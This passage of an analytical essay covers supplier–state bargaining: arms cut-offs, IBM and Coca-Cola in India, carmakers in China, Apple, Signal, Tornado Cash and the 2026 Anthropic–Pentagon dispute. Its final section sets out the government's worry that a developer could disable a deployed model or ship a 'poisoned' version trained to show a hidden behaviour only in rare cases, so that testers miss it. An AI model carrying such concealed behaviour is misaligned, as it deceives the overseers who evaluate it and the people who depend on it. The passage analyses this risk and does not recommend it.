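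*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, argues that a country's response to a cut-off depends on whether it has another source and whether it thinks the supplier cares about its security. It may give in, bargain, endure the shortage or find new suppliers. A buyer that has been cut off once may therefore be quicker to leave the next time.

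### Software that does not wear out

An AI model needs no spare parts, and a customer that holds the weights can copy them onto new machines indefinitely, which Iran could not do with its F-14s. If the developer refuses to supply anything further, the customer therefore loses nothing it already has.

Some of what a customer needs to run a model does wear out or can be withdrawn. Its computers fail, but it can usually replace them without the developer. The developer can immediately withdraw any engineers it sent to adapt the system, much as intelligence could be withdrawn from Ukraine. The model's knowledge also goes out of date, which matters more for some tasks than others. A model that looks for weaknesses in computer networks needs regular updates, like the F-35's mission data, because opponents keep changing what it has to recognise. A model that summarises old documents could remain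 useful for years without them.

The developer's leverage comes mainly from improving its models, and this kind of leverage starts at zero and grows. Suppose a delivered model is worth 100 a month to the customer, the developer's newest version gains 5 in monthly value with each month of progress, and a rival sells models that are six months behind. If the developer withholds new versions, the customer uses the better of its old copy and the rival's model.

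| Months since delivery | Developer's newest version | Old copy | Rival's model | Monthly cost of refusal to the customer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 3 | 115 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 6 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 12 | 160 | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| 24 | 220 | 100 | 190 | 30 |

The customer's loss stops growing after six months, because from then on it can do at least as well with the rival's model. The developer's leverage then depends on its lead over rivals and no longer on the age of the delivered copy. If the rival caught up, the developer would keep only the leverage that comes from the cost of moving the integration to the rival's model. Turkey faces a similar switching cost because its maintenance system fits the American F-16.

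The arms cases may also overstate the leverage an AI developer would have, because Ukraine, India and Turkey were dealing with a much more powerful state, whereas a developer that sells to a large state is usually the weaker side. The developer may depend on that state for revenue. The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems, for example, got 42% of its 2023 revenue from the United States, according to figures quoted by TWZ. The state can also regulate the developer or bar it from other contracts. Even a developer with a long lead might then find that withholding the next version does it more harm than it does the customer.

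## What happened to companies that handed their technology to host governments?

A mining company choosing where to dig can compare several countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk its shafts and built its smelter, it can't move them, and the government can raise taxes or seize the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon described this reversal in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and scholars call it the obsolescing bargain. It is a form of hold-up by the state, so it is relevant to an AI developer that hands a system to a state stronger than itself.

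### Why the bargain turns against the company

Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that while a foreign company's plant is hostage to the host government, local people learn the business and local firms appear that could replace the company. A government that sees large profits leaving the country and nothing new arriving may ask "What have you done for me lately?", a question Eden (2000) quotes from Vernon's last book in *The realist adjusts the sails*.

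When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had prepared by building alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

New technology can protect a company for longer. A government that seizes a factory gets the methods in use that day but loses the ones the company would have brought later. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, reports Vernon's view that firms regained their early advantage when their industry's technology became more demanding. Kobrin's own example is oil, where deep-water drilling gave foreign companies back some of their power.

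Kobrin tested the theory on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He measured a company's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it owned, since many host governments wanted local owners. Bargaining power explained the outcomes, but manufacturers didn't steadily lose it the way mining and oil companies had. Power could shift to the host government if the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the company's operations elsewhere. In industries where technology kept changing, companies lost power very slowly and could even gain it.

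A company's ownership share is a rough measure of how well it bargained. A company with 60% did badly if it wanted 100% and the government wanted it to have 50%, but fairly well if it wanted 66% and the government wanted it to have 40%. Kobrin also left out eleven companies that no longer manufactured in developing countries, some of which may have lost their bargains completely. And a comparison across countries and industries gives only indirect evidence of how a bargain changes over time. Vachani's study of India, described by Eden and colleagues, looked at the long run, from 1973 to 1985, and also found that companies with more advanced technology were better at protecting their bargains.

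Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, found that the share a company could keep depended on competition from other multinationals as well as on its technology. IBM's experience in India shows how much difference such competitors can make.

### IBM and Coca-Cola leave India

According to Mistree's *From Produce and Protect to Promoting Private Industry* (2018), IBM imported used computers into India, refurbished them in Bombay and rented them out for as much as $190,000 a year. The Indian government asked IBM in 1966 and 1968 to share ownership of its Indian subsidiary. IBM replied in 1968 that it would rather leave, and the government gave way.

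An Indian law that took effect in 1974 limited foreign ownership of most companies to 40%, with higher limits for those that used advanced technology or only exported. IBM offered to manufacture more for export and to help with India's data-processing programmes. In 1976 it also proposed to split its Indian business in two and give up control of one part. The government insisted that the 40% limit apply to the whole business, and IBM closed its Indian operations in May 1978.

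In *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development*, Negandhi and Palia (1987) attribute the change mainly to the arrival of other suppliers. European and Japanese companies were competing for business abroad, and Indian firms could build small computers from imported components. Britain's International Computers Limited accepted the 40% limit, and the American company Burroughs agreed to a joint venture with the Indian group Tata.

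IBM's threat to leave was credible, since it eventually carried it out. But leaving hurt India much less in 1978 than it would have ten years earlier, as figures from Grieco's *Between dependency and autonomy* (1982) suggest:

| Period | IBM's share of computers installed in India | Average delay between a model's US and Indian introduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1960–66 | 73.8% | 4.4 years |
| 1967–72 | 73.0% | 8.3 years |
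| 1973–77 | 3.1% | 3.7 years |
| 1978–80 | None | 2.6 years |

IBM had weakened its own position by bringing old machines to India. Its main product there, the 1401, dated from 1960 and cost 93 cents per bit of main memory. The newer models it hoped to introduce next cost at least 21 cents per bit. By 1975, India's state-owned manufacturer had a computer that cost 14 cents per bit. The newer models that IBM could withhold were therefore no better, by this measure, than what India could already make.

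The delay shown in the table fell furthest between 1973 and 1977, while IBM was still in the country, because India began importing newer computers directly. IBM's departure therefore didn't cause most of the improvement. Self-sufficiency also had a drawback. Mistree argues that policies favouring state-owned manufacturers held the industry back until 1984. Until then, for example, the government barred private firms from making 32-bit machines.

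IBM's Indian subsidiary brought in only 0.07% of the company's net income, and giving in to India could have hurt IBM elsewhere, since it operated in 125 countries and Nigeria and Indonesia were making similar demands. It was winning Indian contracts again by the mid-1980s, after the government had relaxed its import rules. Negandhi and Palia still think IBM lost more than it gained by leaving, because competitors took its place, but they don't estimate the lost sales.

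In 1977 the Indian government in effect told Coca-Cola to hand over its secret formulas and 60% of its Indian operations or leave (Time, *India May Swallow Coke*). The company was willing to sell a majority of the shares but not to disclose the formula (Business Standard, *George Fernandes*). It left, and a government-owned bread manufacturer launched a replacement called Double Seven (ThePrint, *The sarkari cola*). Coca-Cola returned in 1993, after India had loosened its ownership rules (Daily Meal, *Why Coca Cola Was Once Banned In India*).

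A soft-drink recipe doesn't go out of date, so if Coca-Cola had disclosed its recipe, the loss would have been permanent, and it would have had no improved version to offer later. The company also had little to threaten India with. The industry minister, George Fernandes, told the Parliament of India (1977) that it worked in a "low-priority high-profit area", so the government could easily do without it.

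### Technology for market access in China

Foreign carmakers in China accepted terms much like those IBM had refused. Under a 1994 policy, they could own at most half of a Chinese car manufacturer, and their joint ventures had to set up research centres and use local parts. The Chinese partner was always a state-owned company, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024). The carmakers had much more to gain than IBM. China accounted for more than 30% of the vehicles General Motors sold worldwide, according to *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015).

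Edward Prescott, Thomas Holmes and Ellen McGrattan built a model of the world economy to estimate what such exchanges cost. In the model, a company can use a car design in every country at once, so the value of creating it depends on how much of the return each country lets the company keep. They worked out how much technology China must have required companies to hand over, given the actual pattern of foreign investment, and compared this with a world in which China required none.

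They estimated that by 2010 China's policy had left advanced countries with about 5% less technical knowledge than they would otherwise have had, because companies expected to keep less of the return on new ideas. They also estimated that more than half the technology Chinese firms owned had come from foreign firms. They inferred both figures from investment flows, so the figures depend on their model being right.

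Companies still accepted the exchange, partly because the rights they gave up applied only in China. GM's partner SAIC shared the right to make certain GM models in China but couldn't sell them in the United States. Similarly, when a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly owned a patent in China, the Chinese firm was almost never named on the matching patent abroad. Prescott accepts that some technology will leak to countries with weaker patent protection, but the model doesn't include this leakage.

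A company can own the right to a design without knowing how to make a good car. Bai and colleagues used surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014 to measure what the Chinese partners learned. They compared each model's relative strengths rather than its overall quality, which could have been misleading because good Chinese firms might have attracted good foreign partners. For instance, BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) made fuel-efficient ones. If the partners were learning, Brilliance's own cars should have been relatively strong on engines and FAW's on fuel economy.

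They did find this, but the effect was modest. When a venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its partner's own models of the same type scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than other Chinese cars. In the published version of the study, Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' cars to the ownership link. That figure excludes anything the whole industry learned from foreign carmakers.

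Chinese firms without foreign partners also improved a great deal. Their cars went from 348 defects per 100 vehicles in 2001–03 to 133 in 2014, while the partners' cars went from 485 to 123. The joint ventures' cars still had fewer, at 95. A 2023 version of the study estimated that the ownership requirement raised the partners' sales by only 0.9% to 3.9% between 2007 and 2014, compared with unrestricted foreign investment. The requirement therefore seems to have taken few sales from foreign carmakers over that period, and most of the competition they faced would probably have come without it.

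The early joint ventures mainly assembled imported kits and transferred little technology. Learning increased as a venture built more cars, and was stronger where more workers moved between firms and where firms shared suppliers. Firms rarely transferred patents. Bai and colleagues treat this evidence as suggestive, but it indicates that much of the useful knowledge was tacit, meaning that it lay in people's skills and couldn't be fully written down.

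### Payment now and a stronger rival later

Suppose access to a market is worth 30 a year to a company for ten years. In return, the company must give a local partner a technology that stays competitive for L years, and the partner needs m years to master it. In each year that the partner can sell a competitive product, the company loses 20 in that market and another 20 in other countries. For values of L between m and 10, the company's total gain is

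300 − 40 × (L − m).

| Situation | L | m | Company's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Technology ages slowly | 10 | 4 | 60 |
| Technology ages faster | 6 | 4 | 220 |
| Technology is obsolete once mastered | 4 | 4 | 300 |
| Technology ages slowly, but engineers teach the partner | 10 | 1 | −60 |

If the partner can't sell abroad, the gain in the first case rises from 60 to 180. Keeping partners out of foreign markets was therefore worth a lot to GM and other companies. But the formula applies only if the partner copies the technology without improving it. A partner that has learned enough to improve the technology by itself remains a competitor after the original design is obsolete.

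A company that refuses the exchange gains nothing and may still lose if a competitor accepts. Suppose two companies have equally good technology, with L = 10 and m = 4. If both accept, they share the local market, worth 180, and each loses 120 abroad. If only one accepts, the other still loses 120 abroad to the new rival.

| | Competitor refuses | Competitor accepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company accepts | 60 | −30 |
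| Company refuses | 0 | −120 |

A company asked to hand over its technology does better by accepting, whether or not its competitor accepts, although both would be better off if both refused. A government with several willing suppliers can exploit this. All the world's major carmakers formed joint ventures in China, and Prescott notes that companies had no incentive to complain publicly about the terms. IBM could refuse India's terms even though its competitors accepted, because it had little to lose there and a concession might have spread to its much larger markets.

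AI models become outdated quickly, so a developer that controls the next version and stays ahead of its rivals is in the same position as the manufacturers in Kobrin's fast-changing industries. If it offers a state only its older models, its position becomes more like IBM's.

A customer with the weights and suitable computers can learn to run a model in almost no time, so m is close to zero for the delivered version. Training a better model is harder, because the weights don't include the training data or the experience of the staff who made them, and running a model teaches a customer little about how to build its successor. If the developer's engineers work beside the customer's for years, more of that skill will pass to the customer, as it did between Chinese car firms when workers changed jobs. A developer that wants to keep its leverage over the next version therefore has to be more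 careful about sharing training methods and staff than about delivering one set of weights.

The developer may also find it harder than GM to keep its technology inside one country. GM could rely on American patents to keep its partner's copies out of the United States, where anyone could see a car on sale, but a state can run copied weights in secret on computers abroad. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't confine them to any country, and governments can get them without offering it market access.

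## Does being unable to comply protect a company from a state's demands?

Coca-Cola could have given India its formula, but it chose to leave. Some technology companies have deliberately made themselves unable to comply with certain demands, by making phones they cannot open or message services they cannot read. The programmers of one cryptocurrency service made software they could not stop. Being unable to comply could protect a company, because punishing it would not get the state what it demanded, but in most of these cases the state found something else to demand or someone else to punish.

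### Apple and the locked iPhone

Until 2014 Apple could extract data from a locked iPhone. It had done so for American investigators with court orders in at least 70 cases, according to the federal magistrate judge Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. In September 2014 Apple announced iOS 8, an operating system that encrypts most of an iPhone's data by default. *Encryption Selected Legal Issues*, a Congressional Research Service report, recounts that Apple no longer had what it needed to unlock this data and said it could not comply even with a valid warrant.

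After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one attacker's employer had issued to him. The phone was locked with a numeric passcode. Wrong guesses led to growing delays, and ten of them might erase the data. On February 16, 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Only Apple could do this, because an iPhone will not start an operating system that lacks Apple's cryptographic signature (Congressional Research Service, *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones*).

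Apple had given up its ability to unlock the phone but could still update its software, so the government demanded that it use that power. The government's *Apple iPhone Access Motion to Compel* argued that Apple should obey because it "retains the technical ability to comply". *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (Decker, Donahue and Wilkison, 2016) added that, by Apple's own estimate, the work might take as few as six employees two weeks. In the compliance game, this would be a very low rebuilding cost.

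Apple was more worried about what would follow. It warned in its *Customer Letter* (2016) that the software in the wrong hands could unlock any iPhone that someone physically held. Its lawyers predicted that other prosecutors would seek similar orders within days, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*.

Even with Apple's help, the FBI could not have opened every phone. The Congressional Research Service calculated that trying every four-digit passcode would take about 13 minutes, every six-digit passcode about 22 hours, and every eight-character password of mixed letters and numbers more than 500,000 years. A customer with a long password therefore had protection that Apple could not later remove, even under a court order.

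The courts never ruled on whether Apple had to obey. On March 21, 2016, the government reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone, and a week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The phone held only information about the attacker's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

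At least one official seems to have wanted a ruling against Apple as well as the phone's data. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) reports that a vendor was almost 90% of the way to a solution before the government went to court. The FBI unit responsible for the phone had not asked its partners to check with their vendors. When another unit's vendor succeeded, the first unit's chief was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go on and asked his colleague why he had brought the vendor in. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden an existing way into the phone. But a precedent against Apple would have been useful in many later cases, so the government had a reason to press its demand even if it could get this phone's data elsewhere.

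During the San Bernardino case, Judge Orenstein refused to issue a similar order in New York. The phone in the New York case ran iOS 7, so Apple could have unlocked it. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. Orenstein held that the act did not authorize this order, because Congress had considered legislation that would have the same effect and had not adopted it. The government appealed, but dropped the case that April after someone gave it the passcode. Apple's only court victory in the two disputes therefore came from the limits of the law, in a case where it could have complied.

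### Signal's two dates

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. It also avoids collecting most of the records other services keep, such as contacts and call logs. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded information about two users. Signal could produce only the date and time a user registered and the date the user last connected, according to its *Government Requests* page, where it has published eight such demands.

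Prosecutors seem to have adjusted to this. A later subpoena from Washington, which Signal (2026) published in March, covered 37 phone numbers but requested only the dates when each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24. It handed over the dates for the remaining six. In October 2026 the same court's grand jury asked about four numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal again supplied two dates, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

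Signal's list probably makes its position look somewhat safer than it is, because it includes only the demands that Signal is allowed to disclose. A court at first forbade the company to mention the 37-number subpoena for a year, then relaxed the order after the American Civil Liberties Union intervened. Investigators can also read messages by seizing the phone of someone in the conversation.

But Signal's inability to comply did end these demands. A subpoena covers only records that exist, and engineering can't recover records that Signal never made. In San Bernardino, the data was still on the phone, so new software could help the FBI get it.

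### Apple and the British notice

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data, including backups, on the customer's own devices. Because Apple never holds the keys, it cannot read the data even in response to a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Ministers in London responded with a technical capability notice. This secret order can require a company to change its services so that investigators can use their legal powers (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*).

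A British government spokesperson told Martin that the notice only required Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. Apple could not use inability as a defence, because the notice forbade it from losing that ability. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users, which appears to have satisfied the government in practice, although the notice's contents are still secret.

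Apple could not switch off the encryption feature for people who already used it, because it did not have their keys. But it still controlled their iCloud accounts, so it announced that they would have to turn the feature off themselves to keep those accounts.

The United States objected to the notice because it could have exposed Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand as it affected Americans. The Financial Times reported a new order that September. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal recounts this history in a judgment of November 19 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), the new demand covered only British users, and Apple went back to the tribunal in July 2026 to challenge it.

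The November judgment confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, a fact the government had refused to admit for almost two years. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). American pressure on Britain seems to be at least part of the reason.

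A state with a modest market can get more from a global company by making a narrower demand, for control over only its own residents' data. Suppose the feature is worth 5 to Apple in Britain and 95 elsewhere, and that leaving the British market would cost Apple 60. Apple would leave rather than give Britain access to customers' data worldwide, which would cost it 100. But it would comply with a demand for access only to British customers' data, which would cost it 5.

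### Tornado Cash and its programmers

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a pool on the Ethereum network and later withdraw them to new addresses. A cryptographic proof shows that the person withdrawing made a deposit, without revealing which one. Smart contracts, programs that run on the network's many computers, operate the pools. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change these contracts. After that, nobody could stop the pools or turn a user away.

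The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying it had been used to launder more than $7 billion, some of it for North Korean hackers. Americans could no longer legally use it, but the pools kept running. Six users sued, and the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The law allowed the Treasury to block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. Hart and Moore defined control of an asset in nearly the same way. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

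Courts treated the programmers of Tornado Cash more harshly than the software itself. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and held the makers responsible for the way Tornado Cash worked. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The American prosecutors stressed what the programmers still controlled, including a website that people used to reach the pools.

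Even if later courts overturn these convictions, being unable to stop the contracts did not spare either man a trial. They had chosen to give up that power, and a court can judge that choice. The website also mattered because prosecutors could point to it as something the programmers could have changed but didn't.

### What each countermove costs the state

A state can order a company to rebuild an ability, as the FBI tried to do with Apple. Rebuilding takes little effort if the company has kept a way to change the system, but the state needs a law that clearly allows the order. The All Writs Act was a doubtful basis for the Apple order, and in 2026 the US government threatened to use another law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic. If the state succeeds, it may also weaken its own security, since its officials and companies use the same phones as everyone else.

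A legislature can require companies to build systems that can comply with the state's demands. The main American example is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, which requires telephone companies to design their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. Such a law saves the state from fighting each company separately, but the state may have to help pay for the changes. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that the telephone companies already had. Built-in access can also attract intruders. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

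CALEA still left many companies free to be unable to comply. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress explicitly excluded "information services", and a telephone company need not decrypt a customer's messages if it doesn't have the key. The FBI therefore had to rely on the much older All Writs Act against Apple. Britain's notices fill this gap by letting the government require one company at a time to be able to comply. That is quicker than passing a new law for each technology, but the secrecy of the notices led to two years of litigation and a quarrel with the United States, Britain's closest ally.

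Punishing the makers is the only one of these countermoves that works after everyone has lost control of a system. But it doesn't restore control. The Tornado Cash contracts kept running after the arrests. The state gains mainly by deterring other programmers, including some whose work it would have wanted. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring further charges of unlicensed money transmission over truly decentralised software whose makers never control users' money. The state must also be able to arrest the makers, which is difficult if they are anonymous or live in an unfriendly country.

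Finally, a state can keep the product out of its market. This harms its own residents, who lose a service they wanted, and other businesses if the block is imprecise. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it also cut off unrelated services that used Amazon's and Google's computers. Russia lifted the ban in 2020 but began restricting Telegram again in 2025. In Britain, Apple removed only one feature, so the government avoided the much greater disruption of losing iPhones. British customers who wanted the feature now have less protection against both hackers and the police.

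### Who should decide what a company is able to do?

Governments complain that these designs let a company overrule a judge. Decker and colleagues wrote that Apple had "deliberately raised technological barriers" to lawful warrants, and that the law, not Apple's "technological fiat", should decide whether the FBI could search the phone. In its statement to Martin, the British government compared online data with a home, a parcel or a car, all of which a judge can allow the police to search. On this view, a company that sells privacy profits from a design that harms victims of crime, and nobody elected it to make that choice.

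Apple's defenders answer that a capability built for one judge will spread beyond that judge's case. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that an employee could leak the San Bernardino software, or that someone could adapt it to run on other iPhones. It also asked whether Apple would have to comply with similar requests from other governments. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* calls the British powers "dangerous, disproportionate and intrusive". The comparison with a home is weak here because the police can search one house without weakening the locks on all the others.

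The governments have a stronger case when they object to companies making such decisions alone than when they defend secret orders. CALEA is a public law, so voters could see what it required. Britain's Parliament passed the 2016 act that permits technical capability notices, but the government then tried to hide even the existence of Apple's. According to a letter from two members of Congress, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Apple was allowed to discuss the matter with the American vice president and attorney general, but not in any detail with Congress. Orenstein's ruling supports a similar distinction. He held only that prosecutors could not use a general statute to get a power that Congress had considered and not granted, not that Apple had a right to sell phones that nobody could search.

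### How often did inability settle the matter?

Inability to comply settled the demands that Signal has published. It also defeated the sanctions on Tornado Cash's contracts, though that took more than two years and did not protect the programmers. It did not settle either of Apple's disputes. When Apple could not supply the data, the FBI demanded changes to the software that guarded it, and Britain demanded changes to the design of the service. CALEA imposes its demands even earlier, before a network exists. Inability may work more often than these well-known disputes suggest, because cases in which an investigator hears that a company has no data and gives up rarely make the news.

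The difference seems to have two causes. The demands on Signal concerned the past, which the company could not change, whereas those on Apple concerned what it could build next. Apple could also still update the phones and controlled the iCloud accounts, while Signal could not use its remaining powers to recover old messages.

If a state asks an AI developer for last month's records of a customer's prompts, a developer that never collected them has nothing to hand over, like Signal. But if it still produces new versions, a state can order it to add monitoring or an off switch to the next one, and the developer, like Apple, would be able to comply.

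Whether an order to alter software achieves anything depends on who holds the machine it runs on. The FBI had the San Bernardino phone in its possession and could have had the software it wanted from Apple loaded onto it. A foreign government that wanted to cut off an air-gapped customer would need that customer to install the altered model, and a customer that suspected this could keep running the old one. When the state making the demand is also the customer, it can install whatever it forces the developer to make.

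## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

In 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on the use of its Claude models. The Department was both a customer and an arm of the state, and it ran the models on its own systems. Anthropic had no way to switch those models off, but the Department still excluded the company. Officials first said that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and later that it might tamper with the next version.

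### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in her August 2026 judgment. Anthropic gave each model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested the model with prompts that resembled real work, and had to approve it before it went into use. After that, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model, or read the Pentagon's prompts.

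Claude Gov included a simple monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the tool could not block anything. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene.

The usage policy that applied to the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these two restrictions caused the dispute. Both existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

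Two Anthropic executives described all this in sworn declarations. An independent inspection would have been stronger evidence, but the Department offered no evidence against the declarations, even though it was in a good position to do so.

Anthropic lacked access because other people ran the secure systems it supplied, and this does not seem to have been a bargaining move. The case is therefore better evidence of how lacking access affects a developer's bargaining position than of what happens when a developer visibly gives up a power it once had.

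### From contract talks to exclusion

The restrictions caused no trouble for two years. In that time, the Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new installation of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did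 not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, his negotiators could not concede the point on their own authority.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Lin's account, which relies on an Anthropic executive's undisputed description, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Department's term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Department, its affiliates and every other agency from working with the company. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel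 it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it rest on opposite claims about whether the state needed the company. Both could still be useful in a negotiation, because either could hurt Anthropic. Having no switch to control its deployed systems did not protect Anthropic from either threat, because it could meet the demand by signing a new contract.

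Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

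The penalty was far larger than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while its two-year agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million.

The lack of a switch probably made the break easier for the Department. Its copies of Claude would keep working after the talks failed, so it had less to lose if they did, and it could look for a replacement while still using Claude. A developer with a switch could have asked for something in return for those six months. But Anthropic may have lost little by being unable to do so, because Amodei had already offered an orderly transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it.

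### From the switch to the next version

Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced it. By his account, Anthropic's risk level rose in four steps, as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. None of these steps involved a new finding about what Anthropic could do to the models.

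The government's account of the danger then changed over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Where the government set out its worry | What it feared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Michael's memo | Mainly that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation; also hidden changes in new models |
| March 17 | Michael's first declaration in court | That Anthropic would "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation |
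| March 24 | Michael's second declaration | Only the risk in model updates |
| Summer | Briefs for the final judgment in California | That Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version |

By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". Lin took this shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

Michael had already raised the worry about new versions in the first memo, though. It is also a stronger argument than the worry about a remote switch, because the Department can inspect its own network for a switch, while a new model is harder to check. Testers can try only some of the prompts the model will later receive, and a developer that wanted to hide a behaviour could train the model to show it only in rare circumstances.

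The argument has two weaknesses. The Department decides when to install a new version, so Anthropic could not force one on it during an operation. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If every supplier's next version might contain something hidden, that risk is no reason to exclude one supplier in particular. According to Lin, the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust".

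### The exception by telephone

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations seems to come from a meeting on December 4, 2025. In his March 24 declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions.

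Allowing exceptions to a ban gives the customer more freedom on paper, but it can make planning riskier. Under a flat ban, military planners know in advance that they cannot use Claude for a certain task, so they plan without it. If Anthropic might grant an exception, they could build a plan that depends on its approval and then be refused. The contract would create a hold-up problem by leaving the decision to Anthropic when the Department had the fewest alternatives.

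The exception would also have weakened Anthropic's position, because a company that can grant one cannot say, as Schelling's truck drivers could, that it is unable to comply. An officer could call the company with lives at stake, and refusing would then be the company's choice.

Anthropic could not have stopped the Department from going ahead without calling the company, or even have known that it had. The veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking was therefore a legal one, and the Department would have risked only a contract dispute by ignoring it. The veto issue also does not seem to have ended the talks, since the two sides negotiated for another three months after the December meeting.

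Michael's other example of interference was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a real operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put into the court record said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

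The episode shows how little a developer needs to do to alarm a military customer. Michael didn't identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use, but he wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Something an executive said thus led to suspicion that Anthropic was ready to use a shutoff switch, which it had never had.

### The California judgment

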